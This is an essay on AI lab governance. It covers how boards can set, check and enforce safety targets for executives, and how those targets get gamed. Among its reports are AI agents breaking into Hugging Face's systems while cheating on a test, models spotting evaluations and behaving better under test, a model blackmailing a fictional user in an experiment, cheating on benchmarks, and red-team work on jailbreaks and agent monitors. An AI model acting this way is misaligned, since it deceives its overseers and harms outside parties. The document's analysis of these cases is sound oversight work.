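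A board could also try to hire a conscientious leader. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) studies a manager who divides a company's resources between two goals, one easy to measure and one hard. Paying well for the easy goal pulls resources away from the hard one, and raising the pay for the hard goal encourages the manager to game a bad measure. The paper shows that the company can do better by hiring someone who cares about the hard goal more than the company does. It can then pay well for the easy goal and very little for the hard one, because the manager's own preferences keep the hard goal from being neglected.

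Chaigneau and Sahuguet think this may explain why companies with public environmental and social commitments often tie so little executive pay to them, which a critic they cite calls window dressing. The same could be true of Anthropic, so the apparent lack of a safety condition in its leaders' pay isn't good evidence that its board neglects safety. But the argument works only if the board can recognize a leader who really cares about safety. Everyone who wants to run an AI company has a reason to claim to care, and people can change under commercial pressure.

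Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and those that are hard to measure into another. A lab could pay its head of security partly by how quickly the team closes known security holes, and pay its long-term researchers a fixed salary. This doesn't work for the chief executive, whose job is to decide how to divide resources between those teams.

### Computing power spent on safety

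Inputs such as money, staff and computing power are the easiest things to count. Computing power is the most interesting of these because safety research competes for it with capability research and customers. The amount safety research gets is therefore better evidence of the leader's priorities than a speech.

OpenAI set itself the best-known target of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

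OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left, and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team had never come close to 20 percent. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

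The promise was smaller than it sounded because "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, when OpenAI had far less computing power than it expected to have later. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by then, so it owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in total in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, it could keep its promise while the team's share fell from 5 percent to below 0.2 percent.

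It was also nearly impossible to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the company could have argued in May 2024 that it planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year. It had set no interim amount and no consequence for falling short, and it had named nobody outside the company to confirm the figures. A target such as "at least 5 units by July 2024, according to the usage logs" would have been much harder to evade, and a board could have checked it in an afternoon.

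Anthropic disclosed more useful figures in 2026. In one sampled week, safety work used 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the portion driven by AI systems. These are the most precise figures for any measure in this section, but their meaning depends on three choices.

A target must first specify the total that the percentage is a share of. Research and development figures leave out the computing power a lab uses to serve its customers. If research and development used half of the lab's computing power, the 6 percent would be 3 percent of the total. A lab could therefore truthfully report 12, 6 or 3 percent for the same week. The 12 percent figure is the least suitable for a target because a lab could raise it just by giving more of its existing safety work to AI systems.

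Safety's share also depends on which week the board samples. Suppose that a lab normally uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for other research, and that it starts a training run that takes another 100. Safety's share halves to 3 percent, although the safety researchers still have their 6 units. In the weeks before a launch, evaluations might double safety's usual compute use and raise its share to about 11 percent. A leader who knew which week the board would sample could schedule work around it. Averaging over the whole year would prevent this, and so would letting the checker pick several weeks at random after the year is over.

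The hardest choice is what to count as safety. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons clearly counts, and it also makes the product easier to sell. Training it not to make up facts is good for users, but customers demand that anyway. If a lab started counting more of this work as safety, its safety share could double from 6 to 12 percent without any change in what its researchers did. A board that wants to correct for neglect should count only work that the company wouldn't do for commercial reasons. That line is blurry, so the board should at least define it in writing before the year starts and keep the same definition each year.

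Rewarding leaders for the share of computing power that goes to safety can distort research, even if the share is reported honestly. Some valuable safety work, such as thinking through how a new kind of model might fail, needs little computing power. A leader who has to maximize the share will prefer projects that use a lot of chips. Computing power therefore works better as a required minimum than as a basis for bonuses. A minimum stops a leader from giving the safety team too little computing power, which Leike complained about, and otherwise leaves the researchers alone.

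### Reports and audits on time

A process measure records whether the company took a particular step, such as sending the board an evaluation report or letting auditors in by a certain day. It has almost no noise, because there is little room for error in recording whether a report arrived by 30 June. But it is prone to distortion, because a company can meet the deadline with a thin report.

Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a similar case in home remodeling. Contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can make a family miserable. Their explanation is that a homeowner can't easily measure things like attention to detail or helpful advice, and a builder with a bonus for speed would skimp on them. Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time, because commercial buyers can specify quality and monitor it. They concede that the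 reason may simply be that homeowners keep changing their minds about the design.

If they are right, a board should reward a leader for delivering reports on time only after it has specified what a report must contain. It could require the evaluators to list the dangerous capabilities they tested for, the hours they spent, the access they had and anything they didn't have time to test. Readers can check such a list without being experts on AI, and a long report that only offers reassurance wouldn't meet the requirement.

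The deadline should also depend on the release date rather than the calendar. A report due on 30 June comes too late if the company launched the model on 15 June. A fixed date can also encourage the kind of timing that Heinz's managers practiced, such as finishing the most worrying model in July. A deadline of two weeks before any release avoids both problems and gives the board time to act on the report.

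Process measures are more useful with neglectful leaders than with conscientious ones. They ensure that somebody runs the tests and that the board hears the results, but they don't ensure that the tests are good. Leaders have almost complete control over whether they meet these targets, so they can't easily blame a miss on bad luck.

### Incidents, jailbreaks and repairs

Outcome measures are closer to what a board wants. The most obvious is the number of serious incidents in a year, such as a model helping someone break into a computer network, but these counts are too small to show much about a lab's safety. If one lab averages four serious incidents a year, a safer one averages three, and incidents occur independently, the safer lab will record at least as many as the other in about 43 years out of 100. A board that pays for the lower count will often reward the wrong leader.

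Incident counts are also badly distorted, because a lab can lower its count by looking less hard for incidents. A board could reduce this problem by counting near misses too and giving credit for reporting them. Near misses are more common than disasters, so including them makes the count less noisy. But a rise in reports would then be a good sign in some years and a bad one in others, which makes the count a poor basis for a bonus. The count is best used to trigger an investigation, as in Holmstrom's suggestion to check further only after a bad outcome.

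Jailbreak resistance is more promising. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and testers can look for one at any time, without waiting for a criminal to find one. The result depends heavily on how hard they try. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an Anthropic system that screened a model's inputs and outputs. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the system refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical. Anthropic then opened a more permissive version to the public, and someone found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

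A target for jailbreak resistance has to specify the testers' skill, their hours and the reward for success. It also has to limit how often the model may refuse harmless requests, because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. With those conditions, "no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours of expert attack" is a meaningful result that a lab can obtain within months. This result covers only the risk that people misuse a model, not the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Tests may miss that second risk if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

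Luck affects these results too, because someone may discover a new kind of attack that works on every lab's models. The standard remedy in Holmström's lecture is to compare an agent with others who face the same conditions. An attack that gets through only one of the leading models is much stronger evidence about that lab's leader than an attack that gets through all of them. Holmström also warns that such comparisons discourage cooperation. A lab that gains when its competitors' models fail has less reason to warn them about an attack it has found, and the public would be worse off. A board could address this by giving a lab credit for every attack it shares.

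Of these outcomes, the time a lab takes to fix known failures may be the best suited to a one-year target. A large lab probably learns of enough weaknesses in a year for the average repair time to be reasonably stable, and the leader can affect it directly by assigning more engineers. Fixing a known weakness usually makes the model safer, provided the engineers fix the underlying problem and not just the prompt that exposed it. A tester can check this by trying variations of the original attack.

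Suppose the target is to fix each failure within 30 days. In his lecture, Holmström describes salespeople with a monthly target who put off sales to the next month once they have reached it or have no hope of reaching it. An engineering team could similarly move on to newer problems and leave the hardest failure open for months, because after the thirtieth day it counts as a miss even if the team fixes it later. Paying by the average number of days that failures stay open avoids this, as long as the average includes failures that nobody has fixed yet.

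A target for fixing known failures still gives a perfect score to a lab that never looks for any. So outside testers should supply at least part of the list of failures, and timing should start when they report a problem rather than when the lab agrees that it is one.

### Benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Safety benchmarks are tempting for a board because labs can run them in hours, the result is a single number, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. However, some of them mostly measure how capable a model is.

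Ren and colleagues demonstrated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), titled after their term for passing off ordinary AI progress as safety progress. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

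Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The correlation was about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and much weaker for resistance to jailbreaks. On a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more. The models were from 2024 and earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date, but the method works on any generation of models.

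A leader with a target for TruthfulQA could probably have met it by training a bigger model, which they wanted to do anyway. In the bonus formula, making the model bigger had a large g and a small f, or a negative f if greater capability also brings greater danger. Holmstrom's 1979 test leads to the same conclusion. If a board already knows how capable a model is, and the safety score depends almost entirely on that, the board learns almost nothing from the score about the leader's efforts on safety.

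A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whether the improvement came from safety research or from size. But a safety target is meant to get a leader to do something that competition doesn't already reward, and a benchmark score that rises with every new model can't do that.

Some later work tries to separate the two. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues published the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model is honest rather than whether it is right. They first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. Then they give it a reason to answer differently, such as a job as a company's spokesperson, and see whether it contradicts itself. A model isn't penalized for sincerely stating a false belief. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a leader couldn't expect to meet a target on this benchmark just by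 building a larger model.

A board can apply the same idea to older benchmarks by comparing a model's score with those of similarly capable models. A safety score of 85 is unimpressive if equally capable models average 88, but much more interesting if they average 70. The comparison requires enough similar models for a sensible average, which is a problem for the lab with the most capable model. The test questions must also stay secret, because otherwise the leader can take the second route in Gibbons' model and train on them.

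## Who checks the results, and how they can be gamed

Even with a good measure, a board depends on whoever reports the result. People who work close to the leader see the most, but they usually have the most to lose by reporting bad news. An outsider can be blunt but may never find out that something is wrong.

### The safety team

A lab's own safety team runs many of the tests, so it is often the first to know that a model has failed one. It can read the training records, question the engineers and repeat an experiment the same day. But the team's members work for the leader whose results they are checking, and much of their pay is stock that may lose value if they delay a launch.

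They can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. He is not a neutral witness, but staff who have just seen three colleagues fired might well hesitate to take bad news to a board committee.

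Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2024 for paying evaluators, as well as the head of safety, a fixed cash salary, which would remove the conflict of interest that comes with owning stock. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had suggested something similar and reported the strongest objection he knew of, which is that an evaluator who owns equity stands to lose money by stopping a launch, so others have a reason to believe the warning. Equity also makes evaluators ordinary employees, and colleagues may accept a costly decision more readily from one of their own than from someone they associate with a rival group.

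Ideally, a company would decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response doesn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems. Greenblatt agrees but doesn't expect companies to do this. He still concludes that they should pay risk evaluators in cash.

Checkable targets strengthen the case for paying evaluators in cash instead of stock. If a leader has already agreed that a failed test delays the launch, the evaluator only has to show that the model failed, and nobody needs proof of the evaluator's sincerity. Matching OpenAI's average stock award in cash for 50 evaluators would cost roughly $75 million a year, which looks manageable. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because senior executives also influence risk decisions and own far more stock.

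### The board committee

A committee of directors can act on bad news, but it mostly sees what other people send it. Its members may own company stock, and a report that the chief executive has neglected safety also reflects badly on the directors who kept them in the job.

Anthropic's board has one formal checking role under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. When Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by how little it adds to the risks that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The directors therefore share responsibility for the judgment, but they rely on a report that the company's staff wrote.

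The board committees in the White House accord should be better informed, because outside auditors also report to them. If those reports go straight to the committee, the chief executive cannot soften them first.

### Auditors the company pays

An outside auditor doesn't report to the leader but still wants to keep the company as a customer. Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose more than an audit fee by publishing something damaging. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should do this work.

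The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. A federal task force on AI is due to report on risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

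Illinois has gone further by making annual audits compulsory for frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay allows time to build auditing expertise. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026); the larger sum is about a sixth of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay package.

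The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. According to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer hires the auditor. It also writes the framework, so it can make the audit easy to pass by promising very little.

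### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab but for another organization. The idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated. They had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to analyze that they left much of the work to AI agents, and Greenblatt found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

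In September Dario Amodei pledged to bring evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". But two anonymous sources told Reuters that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

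Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

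OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and they are a good deal narrower than Altman's promise. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
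- METR will examine misbehavior in a single large training run.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Nobody in these groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The most important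 criticism, from thezvi, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

What an embedded evaluator could lose by reporting bad news depends on how it is funded. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR also reports that it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. It therefore doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs them to grant access. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published about its June test of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

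METR doesn't seem to have lost access so far because of unwelcome findings. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR the next month. But a report that the chief executive missed a safety target would test the relationship much more, since an engineering team can fix a weakness in a monitoring system and take some credit for the fix.

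### Regulators

A regulator depends less on the company's leader than other checkers do, because the leader neither pays it nor chooses it. It may be able to demand documents that a company would never volunteer, but it usually gets involved late. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he can prove this, his office has learned far more than most outsiders, but it did so months after the events.

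Regulators risk losing political support. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so a federal official who wanted to block a model couldn't count on the White House. The United States has no agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei called for one in June, along with compulsory outside testing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

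UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR's access may be similar, but it has less power than those inspectors because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose who inspects it and send them away.

### Checking the leader or the paperwork

The arrangements of 2026 differ widely in how much they would help a board check the earlier target of fixing each known failure within 30 days.

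| Arrangement | What the checker establishes | Use for checking the leader's target |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How the company handles risks and incidents | Good, if the board asks METR to check the target |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Answers to agreed questions about selected models and tests | Poor, unless the target matches one of the questions |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls work as intended | Fair, if the board adds a pass mark and a date |
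| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company followed its own framework | Checks paperwork only, unless the framework includes the target |

Anthropic's policy also provides for a yearly third-party review of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, but this too is mostly a check on paperwork. It still has some value, because a company that has to document its tests will find it harder to skip them. A board could also use the Illinois audit to check on its chief executive by writing the executive's targets into the company's framework.

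### Moving work across the deadline

An honest checker can still confirm a misleading result. The simplest way for a leader to produce one is to change when things happen. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) examined the sales of US manufacturers. Because companies end their financial years in different months, the study could separate the effect of the deadline from seasonal effects such as Christmas. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year, and lower at the start, than in the middle, as one would expect if salespeople and executives were pulling orders forward to reach their annual targets.

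A lab leader could do the reverse with bad news by finishing the most worrying model just after the deadline. Hospital managers did similar things with waiting times. Judging by the pattern in Oyer's data, one way to catch this is to measure the months after the deadline as well and look for a sudden reversal.

### Agreeing on an easy target

Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that companies teach managers to mislead them by paying a bonus for reaching a budget target. The manager knows best what is achievable, and gains by understating it. Merchant and Manzoni (1989) studied 54 business units at 12 companies and found that managers typically expected to reach their budget targets eight or nine years out of ten. This isn't all evidence of lying, because companies deliberately made some targets achievable to get budgets they could rely on.

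Jensen's remedy is to base pay on the result, regardless of the target. A leader might receive $10,000 for each percentage point of attacks that a model's safeguards block, whether the target was 80 or 90 percent. The leader then gains nothing by negotiating a lower target. This doesn't work for a release gate, which needs a pass mark, so someone other than the leader has to choose the mark. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own public safety goals and judges its own progress on them.

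### Reporting the best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Luck alone can make this worthwhile. In the study, two identical copies of one model received scores 17 points apart. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, but the statistical problem exists wherever a company can choose which result counts.

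Suppose a model's true rate of blocking attacks is 80 percent, its test results vary around that rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the target is 85 percent. A single test has about a 5 percent chance of reaching the target. The chance that at least one test reaches it rises to about 39 percent with ten independent tests (1 − 0.952¹⁰) and about 73 percent with 27, even though the model is no safer. A checker who sees only the passing result can correctly confirm that it is genuine and still mislead the board about the model's safety.

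### Redefining the goal

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had not defined ASL-4 in the detail promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests to detect when a model was getting close to those capabilities.

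In February 2026 Anthropic changed what counts as a dangerous ability to do AI research. The next threshold had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that it is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model reached the lower threshold, but it no longer commits to doing so.

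Anthropic publicly explained its reasons for the change, and Williams and Freund would rather a company were honest about its constraints than leave promises in place that it won't keep. So it would be unfair to call this plain gaming. But a leader about to miss a target could make the same kind of change for a worse reason, and a board would struggle to tell the difference.

### Models that recognize a test

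An AI model may detect that it is being tested, a difficulty that Jensen's managers didn't have. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for humans.

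Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests it can. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's safety, says the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In early 2026, Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and saw so much of this awareness that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work.

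The effect on a target can be large. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehavior will be 5 × 0.2, or 1 percent, which meets a target of 2 percent or less. If a successor released within a year recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.25 percent. The leader would appear to have cut misbehavior by three quarters, although the new model behaves just as badly in real use.

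Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Transformer reports in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional user after researchers had closed off its other options one by one. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a bad basis for a bonus, because the result depends so much on how persistent the testers are. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model.

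### Guards against gaming

A board can prevent some of these tricks by defining the measure in writing before the year begins. The definition should name the test, the model version, how many tries the company gets and which of them counts. If the company later has a good reason to change the definition, it can report the result under both the old and the new one until the target expires.

Random timing makes it harder to prepare for a check. Suppose a lab reports 20 test results and has manipulated four of them. A checker who picks two at random to repeat has a 37 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, and one who repeats five has a 72 percent chance. Most leaders would hesitate to take that risk if they could lose their job over a single discovery.

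A company can't train a model on the questions in a held-out test because it can't see them in advance. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, keeps sets of prompts in reserve to rotate, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind describe an arrangement in which Google can't see an evaluator's prompts. But a model can still recognize that it is being tested. To get around this, a checker needs records of what the model did in real work, and part of Apollo's job at OpenAI is to find out whether models tried to undermine their developers during internal use.

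The best evidence for having someone other than the company choose the checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with plants that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

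The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. But a lab could copy all of the changes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could pick an evaluator at random from a list of qualified organizations and pay it from a budget that Altman doesn't control. The list would be short at first, because few organizations can do this work and several already have agreements with the labs.

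## What happens when a target is met or missed

If a checker confirms that a leader missed a target and nothing happens, the leader learns that the next target is optional. A board can withhold a bonus, cancel pay it has promised but not yet paid, or take back pay the leader already has. It can also stop a release, dismiss the leader or publish the result. Withholding a bonus is the most familiar of these responses, but a bonus is worth almost nothing to the founder of a frontier lab.

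### A bonus beside a founder's shares

The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year* puts Amodei's salary at $1.4 million. A bonus of 20 percent of that salary would be $280,000, or 0.9 percent of the $30.3 million that his unvested stock units were worth at the end of 2025.

Even this makes the bonus look too large, because the $30.3 million assumes a price of $17.66 a share. The bonus looks much smaller at $83 a share. Anthropic sold shares to the public at that price in November 2026, and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

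| Amodei's stock | Value | $280,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 stock units, at $17.66 | $30.3 million | 0.9% |
| 2025 stock units, at $83 | $143 million | 0.2% |
| All 2025 and 2026 stock units, at $83 | $384 million | 0.07% |
| All shares listed for him, at $83 | $20.4 billion | 0.001% |

The last row overstates what he owns, because the 245 million shares that Financial Express lists for him include options, stock units and shares that he only votes on other people's behalf. The order of magnitude is probably right, though, since The Korea Times values the seven founders' stakes at nearly $150 billion in total, or about $21 billion each. A stake that size would gain $280,000 if the share price rose by about a tenth of a cent.

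The founders also sold 23.65 million of their own shares in the offering, worth almost $2 billion at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. If they sold equal amounts, each received about $280 million, a thousand times the bonus.

The founders' pledge to give 80 percent of their equity to charity could make the bonus matter more to Amodei. If he cares only about the fifth he keeps, the bonus is five times as large relative to his stake, but still less than 0.01 percent of it. If he cares just as much about the causes he plans to fund, the pledge changes nothing. Either way, someone who is giving away about $16 billion is unlikely to change a launch for $280,000.

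Executives who didn't found the company aren't necessarily easier to influence. Krishna Rao's 14 million options were worth about $1.1 billion at the offer price, while 20 percent of his salary is $250,000.

Attaching the condition to stock helps somewhat. The units that Amodei received in July 2026 were worth about $45 million at $83 each. If the board had made the whole award depend on a safety target, he would have had 160 times as much to lose as with the bonus, though still only about 0.2 percent of his stake. Withholding a bonus could also lead employees and reporters to ask why he hadn't received it, but the board could prompt the same scrutiny by publishing the result.

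### Pay that the board can still cancel

A board can put larger sums at risk by deferring pay, which means awarding it now and handing it over years later. The board can cancel the pay before then. A clawback, which recovers pay the leader already has, is harder because the leader may have spent the money and may fight the company in court.

Suppose that a leader gains B by releasing a model before its safety tests are complete. The threat of losing deferred pay deters this only if:

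p · K · e^(−(d+h)T) ≥ B

Here p is the chance that someone finds the resulting harm, K is the pay at risk, and T is the number of years until the leader would lose that pay. The discount rate, d, measures how much less a distant loss hurts than an immediate one, and h is the yearly rate at which leaders escape the possible loss, for example by leaving on terms that let them keep their stock.

For example, if p = 5 percent, K = $30 million, d + h = 0.25 and T = 3, the expected loss before discounting is 5 percent of $30 million, or $1.5 million. Discounting multiplies this by e^(−0.75), or about 0.47, which reduces it to about $0.7 million. A leader who would gain $1 million from the early release will go ahead with it.

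The board could fix this by raising K to about $42 million or p to a little over 7 percent. Raising p is often easier because it requires better checking, while putting more of a leader's existing pay at risk requires the leader's consent.

How hard checkers look depends partly on how they are paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of rewarding private regulators of AI companies. The first pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. In the paper's model, companies see how good the regulator is before deciding how careful to be, so a good regulator can deter unsafe behavior and be left without bounties to cover the cost of being good. The paper recommends the second method, which pays regulators by default and withholds the money when they fail to detect unsafe behavior they should have detected. A board could put a similar clause in an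 outside evaluator's contract, provided somebody later looks for what the evaluator missed.

Harm takes time to surface, so a shorter wait makes it less likely that someone will find it before the board releases the pay. Suppose harm surfaces at a rate of 25 percent a year, so that the chance of someone having found it by year T is the eventual chance multiplied by 1 − e^(−0.25T). With d + h still at 0.25, the threat is strongest when the board holds the pay for about 2.8 years, but it is only a quarter as strong as it would be if someone found the harm immediately. If the leader is more patient and easier to reach, so that d + h is 0.1, the best holding period is about five years and the threat is 43 percent as strong as it would be with immediate discovery. Boards should therefore write contracts that keep h low, which mostly means not handing over deferred stock when a leader leaves.

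For a founder, B can be far more than $1 million. If an early launch raised Anthropic's share price by a tenth of a percent, the shares listed for Amodei would gain about $20 million. With the same p, T and discounting as in the illustration, the board would need to put roughly $860 million at risk to offset that gain. His shares are worth more than that, but he already owns them, so he would have to agree to put them at risk.

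Those shares give him a reason to avoid accidents that would hurt Anthropic. An accident that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost him about $2 billion on paper, even if the board did nothing. The listing terms bar the founders from selling their remaining shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This works like a short deferral, but only a fall in the share price can reduce the payout, so it offers little protection against harm to outsiders that investors overlook or expect someone else to pay for.

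Deferred pay also doesn't work against the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe bankrupts the company, the stock the board would cancel is already worthless, and if the catastrophe is severe enough, there may be no board to cancel it. Deferred pay is best suited to serious but survivable failures, such as a leader hiding a bad test result.

### What banks do

Banks have faced this problem for longer than AI companies, since a trader can earn a large bonus on loans or bets that fail years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators made banks defer a large part of senior staff's bonuses. From 2015 they also required banks to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, and later extended that period to ten years for senior managers under investigation.

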